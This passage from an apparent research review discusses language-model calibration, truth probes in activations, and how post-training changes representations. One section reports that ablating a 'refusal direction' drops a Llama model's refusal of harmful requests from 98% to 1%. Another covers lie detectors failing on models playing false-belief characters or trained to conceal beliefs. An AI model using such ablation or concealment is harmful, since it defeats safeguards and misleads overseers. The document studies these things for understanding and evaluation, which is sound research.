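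Li and colleagues found that, of the four models, the RL model's confidence was the most useful for choosing among its finished solutions. It became informative only after the model had committed to an approach. The OPD model's confidence was useful early in a solution, but later it could be higher for wrong attempts than for right ones.

More than half of the RL model's average gain from the confidence-based vote came from the 2025 AIME, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%. That competition has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The experiment still contradicts any simple rule that reinforcement learning makes confidence useless. It also fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that post-trained models that reason step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2.

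### Does reward sharpen answer probabilities?

One proposed cause of overconfidence is that training for reward concentrates probability on fewer answers. RLHF commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. If p(y) is the probability of answer y after training, p_base(y) its probability before and r(y) its reward, training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_base)

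The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

p*(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best, one can rewrite the quantity being maximized as β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is largest when p equals p*.

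Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer's reward is 1 higher, and β is 0.5. Multiplying the first answer's probability by e² ≈ 7.39 gives 4.43, against 0.4 for the second, and rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives about 0.92 and 0.08. The adjustments in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of base models have the same mathematical form, but their size is whatever lowers log loss, whereas here it depends on the reward.

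Whether sharpening makes the model overconfident depends on which answer gets the reward. Suppose the model's more likely answer is right on 60% of such questions. If a reward model always gives the higher reward to that answer, perhaps because it sounds more plausible, confidence rises to 0.92 while accuracy stays at 60%. If the reward always goes to the right answer, that answer's probability rises to 0.92 when it was already the more likely one and to 0.83 when it was not. The model then chooses correctly every time and is, if anything, underconfident. Sharpening therefore causes overconfidence mainly when the reward is a poor guide to correctness, or on new questions where the model's confidence rises more than its accuracy.

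Xie and colleagues make the stronger claim that repeated updates push even slightly better answers towards near-certainty. With a KL penalty, the optimum doesn't make slightly better answers nearly certain. If the reward difference in the example were 0.1 instead of 1, the first answer's probability would rise only from 0.60 to 0.65. Near-certainty requires a weak penalty, no penalty, or large differences in reward.

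DPO can also push probabilities to extremes. Its loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. If the same response is always preferred in the data, the loss keeps falling however large this gain becomes. The loss also does not depend on whether the final probability matches how often such responses are correct.

The evidence for sharpening is suggestive. Sharpening would produce both the near-absence of middling confidences in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the overconfidence of the Mistral model after DPO. It can also preserve discrimination. If every likelier answer gets the same reward advantage, all the odds grow by the same factor and stay in the same order. Xie and colleagues' GRPO model did keep its AUROC, but its ECE fell, whereas further sharpening should have raised it. Perhaps the model was already too sharp to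 sharpen much more. A more direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to train the same base model with several values of β and measure calibration each time.

### Confident wording and rewarded guesses

Another explanation is that reward models encourage overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) found that reward models used with PPO often favour responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct (as summarized in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). A model trained with such a reward learns to sound confident.

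A preference for confident prose is a natural explanation for overconfident stated confidence, but it accounts less well for changes in answer probabilities. In GPT-4's multiple-choice test, each answer was a single letter, so none was worded more confidently than another, and the preference would have to affect the letter probabilities indirectly. The explanation does not apply to RLVR when the only reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer. It may apply to DPO, because the people or models that choose the preferred responses may have the same bias.

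Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame grading. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right then earns q points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing is better even if q is 0.1. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, a guess would earn q − (1 − q) points on average, and abstaining would be better whenever q was below 0.5. With a three-point penalty, guessing would be better only if q was above 0.75.

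RLVR with a reward of 1 or 0 builds the same incentive into training. This incentive explains why models answer when they should abstain, but why they give wrong answers high probabilities is a separate question. A model could guess every time and still be perfectly calibrated if it gave its poor guesses low probabilities, much as base models do when they answer directly. The grading argument is therefore a better explanation for models not admitting ignorance than for a rise in ECE. It could help explain overconfident wording if graders also reward answers for sounding certain, but that is the bias Leng and colleagues describe.

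### The conversational format

Post-trained models usually receive text in a chat template, which marks each passage as coming from the user or the assistant. Base models do not, so comparing the two usually changes the format as well as the training. To separate these effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each post-trained model both with the chat template and with the plain prompt used for its base model. The table gives the average ECE over the six pairs.

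| Confidence | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

For answer probability, the ECE rose by 0.158 in total. Post-training itself caused most of this increase, even though it raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and the chat template accounted for only about a sixth. The increase varied greatly between models. With the chat template, the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.109, compared with 0.057 for its base model, while Gemma 3 4B went from 0.062 to 0.421. These models had been through several kinds of post-training, so the results do not show which stage caused the increase.

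The last three rows need to be read differently because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model about all four options in turn, three of which were wrong. A model that expressed complete certainty about every option would therefore have an ECE of 0.75. The base models' stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, and post-training made it worse.

They then put a proposed answer in either the assistant's message or the user's message and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. On average, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher, the stated percentage 18 points higher and the confidence expressed in phrases 27 points higher. The ECE was also higher for all three measures. Only one of the four options can be correct, so their confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up to 135–243%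 when the answers were in the user's message and 198–315% when they were in the assistant's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. The bias is easy to confuse with Kadavath and colleagues' earlier finding that models overrate their own samples. But in the MMLU experiment, the assistant's message contained every option in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen, so the higher confidence came from the apparent source of the answer and not only from the model's tendency to find its own choices plausible. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, which may have added to the effect. When asking for a percentage, for instance, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

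The bias also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, though it was often small for individual models. Attributing answers to the assistant raised the ECE of GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, by 0.077 to 0.113 on MMLU. The results are evidence against a simple explanation based on sycophancy, because a tendency to agree with users would predict higher confidence in the user's answers. But they can't show that post-training created the bias, because this comparison did not include the base models.

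### When stated confidence is better

Post-training affects some measures of confidence more than others. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence a post-trained model states can be better calibrated than its answer probabilities. This complicates the idea that post-training simply makes models overconfident. If the probabilities become too extreme, asking the model to state its confidence as a number may give a better estimate, even though the model learned to produce that number during the same post-training.

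Tan and colleagues' later results can be used to test this finding on three post-trained models and five datasets. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than answer probability in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, with an average of 0.287 compared with 0.370. The gap was especially large for OLMo 2 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where the ECE was 0.203 for stated confidence and 0.440 for answer probability.

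The comparison partly reflects how they calculated answer probability. They averaged over tokens, which suits a one-letter answer better than a full sentence. On MMLU, Llama 3.1's answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.107, compared with 0.201 for its stated confidence, although stated confidence was still better for the other two models. So Tian and colleagues' finding holds as a common pattern, but it doesn't establish that a model can report its uncertainty well, because an average ECE of 0.287 is still very large.

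Newer models can be less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of judgment. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano when labelling texts. On a dataset about humour in edited headlines, the ECE was 0.329 for GPT-5-mini and 0.270 for GPT-5-nano. On a dataset about how much control a text's author conveys, the ECE was 0.624 for GPT-5-mini and 0.446 for GPT-5-nano. There are no base-model results for comparison, so post-training may not be the cause.

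Rescaling GPT-5-nano's confidences with labelled examples lowered its ECE on the humour data to 0.008, but its Brier score was still 0.233, barely better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. Even the rescaled confidences therefore contained little information about which labels were right.

Stated confidence can also change during a conversation for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that it changed mainly with the number of turns, though this effect was largely confined to Qwen2.5-7B. In the same dialogues, P(True) distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones well. It hardly changed when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer, and changed mainly when a contradictory answer was introduced.

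## Can truth be read from a model's activations, and is that what the model believes?

Researchers can often tell from a language model's activations whether a simple factual statement is true. The evidence that these activations amount to a belief is weaker, because a probe can pick up a different property that tends to accompany truth, or information that never affects what the model writes.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one reason why a model trained to predict text might represent truth. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, a model can predict the next words better by representing which kind of text it is reading. They trained a one-layer toy model on data with this pattern. The model quickly memorized individual facts, then more slowly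 learned to separate true statements from false ones in its activations, which lowered its loss further. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this explanation. Pretraining alone could therefore produce a truth direction.

### Comparing average activations

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for such a direction in the Llama 2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used short, uncontroversial statements that the models were very likely to understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

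Marks and Tegmark first looked for where in the prompt the model represents a statement's truth. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model two solved examples, followed by the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Replacing activations had large effects at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. Activations at the name probably encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer. They therefore looked for truth at the end of the statement, where the model has read the whole claim but has not yet been asked about it.

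They found the truth direction with the same difference between averages that Du and colleagues later used:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is that of the false ones. To classify a new statement, the probe subtracts the overall average from the statement's activation, multiplies each number in the result by the corresponding number in θ, and adds up the products. If the total is positive, the probe classifies the statement as true. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0) and the overall average is (2, 1). Subtracting the overall average from a new statement's activation of (2.5, 4) gives (0.5, 3), so its score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, and the probe classifies it as true.

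Researchers more often use logistic regression, which finds the boundary that best separates true statements from false ones. If another property also varies in the data and its direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its own direction to cancel the interference. The tilted direction may classify statements well, but it no longer matches the direction in which the model represents truth.

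In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. The two kinds of statement have almost nothing in common except that they can be true or false. Probes transferred less well in the smallest model, whose activations grouped statements by superficial features such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

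Truth probes must use more than the probability of the text. True statements are often more probable than false ones, but this pattern can reverse when statements are negated. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that makes the statement false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and log probability was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on some of the true-or-false datasets.

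### Searching without labels

Comparing averages requires statements that people have already labeled true or false, which is a drawback if the aim is to learn what a model represents about questions people can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

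The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once answered "No" (x⁻). It records the activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions, to remove the difference between the two words themselves. A linear probe converts each result into a probability that the version is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average of this loss over all questions:

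[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The part in square brackets is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other part is zero when at least one of them is 0, which pushes the probe towards confident answers. If the probe gives the "Yes" version 0.8 and the "No" version 0.3, the loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.3² = 0.10. Giving both versions 0.5 is consistent but not confident, and has a loss of 0.25. Giving both 0 makes the second part zero but not the first, and has a loss of 1. Giving them 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025.

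CCS has the same loss whether it gives the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 or 0.05 and 0.95. It therefore divides the questions into two groups without establishing which group has "Yes" as its answer. For simplicity, Burns and colleagues labeled the groups in whichever way gave the higher accuracy.

They tested six models on ten datasets, including film and product reviews, story completion and common-sense questions. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table compares CCS with a logistic regression probe trained on labelled examples and with the models' own answers, adjusted so that each option was chosen equally often.

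| Model | Own answers | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. GPT-J is the only ordinary base model of the kind that now underlies assistants, which predicts each token from the preceding text. CCS was more accurate than GPT-J's own answers, but its accuracy of 61.7% is not far above chance. The labelled probe reached 78.1%, so GPT-J's activations contained much more information about the right answers than CCS recovered.

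Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. This hardly affected most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, as if the model still represented the truth while answering wrongly. Two details weaken this interpretation. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. CCS also stayed accurate only on activations from the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question. On activations from the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

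### The correctness of a model's own answer

A probe trained to predict whether a model's answer is right can succeed by detecting that the question is hard or that the model is uncertain, even if nothing in the activations indicates the right answer.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes of this kind on the base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models answered questions from ten datasets in their own words, and the probes learned to predict which answers were right. The signal was clearest at the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a response that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier work had usually taken the last token of the whole response. The table shows AUROC for the two post-trained models on three datasets: TriviaQA, a set of mathematics problems,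 and Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. The column for output probabilities gives the best result from several methods based on token probabilities or P(True).

| Model and dataset | Output probabilities | Probe at last token | Probe at answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
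| Mistral, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

A probe already reached 0.76 on TriviaQA at the end of the question, before Mistral had written anything. At that point the probe can reflect only the model's general chance of answering correctly, so it resembles Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK).

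Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and tested whether activations could predict the pattern of the answers. Probes identified questions that a model answered correctly at least half the time with an AUROC of 0.88 and 0.86 for the two base models and 0.82 and 0.81 for the post-trained ones. They were much worse at identifying questions to which a model kept giving the same wrong answer, with an AUROC of only 0.59 for both base models and 0.67 and 0.64 for the post-trained ones. An internal signal of truth would be most useful for these persistent errors, because repeated sampling makes the model look confident in its wrong answer.

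Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 30 answers, and it could often find the right one when the post-trained Mistral model produced it only occasionally. Accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories of questions that the model usually got wrong or answered in many different ways, but there was little to gain on questions it usually got right.

### Hidden knowledge

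Results like these suggest that models contain knowledge they do not express, but testing this requires a definition that treats activations and outputs alike. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks the possible answers to a question about it:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and a plausible wrong answer

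K is close to an AUROC calculated within a single question, except that ties count as zero. Because K compares answers to the same question, a probe can't score well merely by recognizing which questions are hard. External methods score answers using only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method has a higher average K than every external method, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

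One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B produced several candidate answers, and the researchers added the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", which had not appeared in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs to rank. Answer probability ranked only three pairs correctly, because the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. P(True) ranked five correctly, and a linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

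Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using post-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The average K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method. This is a relative difference, so if an external method ranked half the pairs correctly, a probe 40% better would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because P(True) worked well for Llama. Llama could recognize some answers as correct when asked, even though it was unlikely to write them.

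In about 7% of cases, the probe ranked a correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers therefore raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% with the model's usual answer to 23.7%. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

The size of the gap depends on the methods compared. The definition covers every possible external method, but the experiment tried only three, and none was trained on labelled answers as the probe was. A better prompt or some training might reveal more of the knowledge. The experiment also included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training hides knowledge or whether the gap already exists after pretraining.

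### Has the probe found truth?

The loss used in CCS does not depend on which answers are true. A probe can minimize it by tracking any property that divides the questions into two groups, provided that the probe can read the property from the activations. For example, a probe could assign a probability of 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question about animals, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its loss would be exactly zero, but it would only have learned to recognize questions about animals.

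*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains how this can happen in practice, drawing on an objection from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). Subtracting the two averages removes the most prominent difference between the versions, the word "Yes" or "No". CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being whether the version is true, but it may be something else.

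Burns and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on others with different subjects and answer labels, and it usually worked about as well as when trained and tested on the same dataset. Training only on Amazon reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% on the other datasets. A probe that had learned to recognize a topic would not transfer like this, but one that had learned what most people would answer might. Labelled data do not fully solve the problem either, because, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate what is true from what people commonly believe.

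An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell distinguished true from false statements well, but it was trained only on affirmative ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that it failed when they inserted "not" into the statements. They concluded that the probe had learned something that correlated with truth in its training data but not beyond it.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to two overlapping directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

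a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only when the statement is affirmative, and runs the opposite way when it contains a negation.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of the two, t_G + t_P. But true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. How well the probe separates them depends on the product

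(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two directions are equally long, the product is zero and the probe can't separate the negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks them backwards. Training on both kinds of statement cancels t_P and leaves t_G. The formula also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in Llama 2 13B, where statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in the early layers. These directions became perpendicular in the middle layers and aligned later, as they would if t_G grew relative to t_P.

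In the post-trained Llama 3 8B, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on topics left out of training, on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on German translations. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in the Llama 3 8B base model and in post-trained models from three other families. The failure under negation therefore seems to come from one-sided training data, so it is not good evidence that models lack a general truth direction.

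### How far the direction transfers

The evidence is weaker that probes can detect whether a model's own answers are correct. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most probes did better than chance, but they rarely did better than a method that used only the model's output probabilities, so their success on new tasks could come from uncertainty already visible in the output. The scoring was also generous, because it gave a probe credit for consistently ranking wrong answers above correct ones. Transfer was better between tasks that require similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several representations of truthfulness, each tied to a kind of skill.

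This need not contradict the findings of Bürger and colleagues, who tested statements supplied by researchers. A model may represent the truth of sentences about cities and animals in much the same way, yet have no common signal for arithmetic errors and misread pronouns.

Results for simple statements also conflict. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 openly available models, both base and post-trained, on three new datasets. Common probing methods did not find a direction that transferred reliably, and in some settings they were less accurate than asking the model. The models' activations represented truth and falsehood asymmetrically and contained a separate signal for statements that were neither. A probe with a single line from false to true must put such statements on one side or the other.

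A probe can track the facts under ordinary prompts but fail to do so when the model adopts another point of view. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to identify the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. These failures would be less surprising if Ravfogel and colleagues are right that models develop a truth direction because knowing which claims appear together helps them predict text, since a conspiracy theorist's claims also appear together.

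### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe may also succeed by memorizing labels rather than by detecting something the model represents. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test for this by training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it learns those nearly as well as the real labels, its success on the real ones may come from memorization. This is less of a concern for linear probes that transfer to new topics. But neither control tasks nor transfer can show that the model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing whether the answer changes.

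Marks and Tegmark did this with directions found from statements about cities, and tested them on statements about Spanish words. They added θ to the activations at the end of each false statement, and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled θ so that adding it moved the probe's output for an average false statement to its output for an average true one. They compared the shift in the model's answers with the original difference between true and false statements. An effect of 0 means the answers didn't change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. The last row shows a direction found from likely and unlikely text instead of statements about cities.

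| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely versus unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

All three kinds of truth probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, intervening on the difference in averages changed the answers far more than intervening on the other probes' directions, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses its direction. The direction for likely text also had large effects on the answers, although it was not a reliable guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it may have had these effects because true statements about Spanish words are nearly always more probable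 than false ones, but they leave the question open. To show that a direction represents truth, researchers therefore need to show both that it affects the model's answers and that it classifies statements correctly even when the false ones are more probable.

Du and colleagues found that the truth direction is highly similar in base and post-trained models, so a model that uses this direction when answering could continue to do so after post-training. But even base models may not use it. In Laubrock's experiment on negated statements, several base models answered poorly although probes could recover the truth almost perfectly from their activations.

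### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that predicting the next token doesn't rule out having beliefs. They say critics who think it does are confusing what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict the next token.

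Herrmann and Levinstein argue, however, that the usual ways of measuring belief won't work on language models. Researchers can learn how likely a person thinks something is by offering bets, or by paying for forecasts according to a proper scoring rule. A language model can't receive the payment, and nobody has shown that it would care about money, but researchers can record and alter its internal states far more precisely than a person's. They therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to choose its output.

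They give four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like. It should be accurate, coherent (a statement and its negation shouldn't both count as true), and uniform (it works the same way across different subjects), and the model should use it. A representation can meet each criterion to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

The evidence for accuracy is strong for simple statements and weaker for persistent errors in a model's own answers. The evidence for coherence is partial. The direction t_G works for negated statements and simple combinations of statements, but the asymmetry that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found suggests that models can represent "not true" and "false" differently. A signal for "neither" isn't incoherent in itself, since a person can also decline to judge a statement.

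Uniformity has the least support, given the failures across tasks and under role-play, and claims about unfamiliar cases depend on this criterion. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 13 models trained to conceal beliefs that the researcher had verified, and concluded that current methods can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Whether models use these representations varies by case. The Llama 2 models' answers about Spanish words changed when Marks and Tegmark moved activations along the truth direction, which is good evidence that the models use it for that task. For the Volvo bus, a probe on Gemma's activations ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, but the model was far more likely to answer "BMW". On Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, that ranking alone isn't enough to call "Volvo Buses" Gemma's belief. The model may have used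 some of the same information when asked to judge "Volvo Buses", since it gave that answer a P(True) of 0.98, but it gave "BMW Group" 0.98 as well.

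## Does post-training change what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer?

Post-training changes a model's answers, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether the model represents something new or only uses the same representations differently. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. They reasoned that a fairly small set of examples should then be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. To test this, they collected 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with responses in a consistent, helpful style.

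Later results fit the hypothesis less well. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that reasoning performance kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, and that suitable post-training made models much better at using new knowledge. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that superficial changes made base models safer and less toxic, but that these models still did worse than fully post-trained ones on grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA.

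Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace part of the dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Supporters cite how few examples post-training needs, how few parameters it has to change, or how much one can achieve without any training, and these may not reflect the same thing. A model could represent everything a task requires and still need many examples to learn how to use it, so benchmark scores can't settle the question, although some critics assume that a model that already has an ability should stop improving after very little training.

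Laubrock derives a prediction that researchers can test on activations: post-training should leave a model's representations largely intact and change the readout.

### Comparing activations before and after post-training

Du and colleagues first asked whether facts affect the answer at the same layers and positions in the base and final versions of a model. Following Marks and Tegmark, they ran each version on a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then mapped how much each replacement affected the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the important positions were the city, the country and the end of the prompt. The correlation between the two versions' maps was at least 0.98 on all seven datasets.

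These correlations overstate how similar the maps are. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels, so the maps automatically match wherever replacing an activation had little effect. The maps still differed at some locations by as much as half the full scale. Facts therefore affect the answer at roughly the same locations before and after post-training, but not necessarily to the same degree.

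Du and colleagues also moved activations between the base and post-trained models. Activations from the base model's run on the true statement nearly always shifted the post-trained model's answer towards "TRUE". Activations from the post-trained model often failed to do the same in the base model. They concluded that a post-trained model can still use the base model's representations of facts but has also developed new ones.

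Truth directions transferred more reliably. On six datasets, a probe fitted to the Llama base model classified the final model's activations about as accurately as a probe fitted to the final model itself, with accuracy ranging from 2.3 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher. The base model's truth direction also steered the final model's answers about as well as the final model's own direction did. For "The city of Paris is in France", steering with the base model's direction changed the final model's answer from a near-certain "TRUE" to a near-certain "FALSE".

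These truth directions came from activations at the end of the statement, before the position where the model answers. The six datasets also did not include the negated statements that Du and colleagues used for their maps. We therefore cannot tell from these results whether post-training changes how a model represents negation, or how it uses a truth direction when it answers.

The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in each version by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. The final Llama model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction lowered this to 1%, but removing the base model's lowered it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%.

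A natural explanation is that refusing is mainly something assistants do. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so it had less refusal behaviour for a direction to capture. The contrast was less sharp in some models. Removing the base model's direction from the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, so its base model must already have had a usable refusal direction. Adding the Llama base model's direction to an SFT version of Llama made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, which Du and colleagues regard as an anomaly. The base and post-trained models also received different conversational templates, which may explain part of the difference between their directions.

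### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

A truth direction that works in both versions doesn't show how well either version uses it when it answers. Laubrock used signal detection theory to compare answers with probes. Psychologists developed the theory to measure separately how well a person can tell two things apart and how readily they give one answer instead of the other.

For each statement, the model's answer score is the logarithm of the probability of "True" minus that of "False". Laubrock measured how well these scores rank true statements above false ones by their AUROC, and converted it into sensitivity:

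d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, gives a d′ of 0, while 0.76 gives 1 and 0.24 gives −1. If the scores of true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations.

The criterion, c, measures the preference for one answer:

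c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

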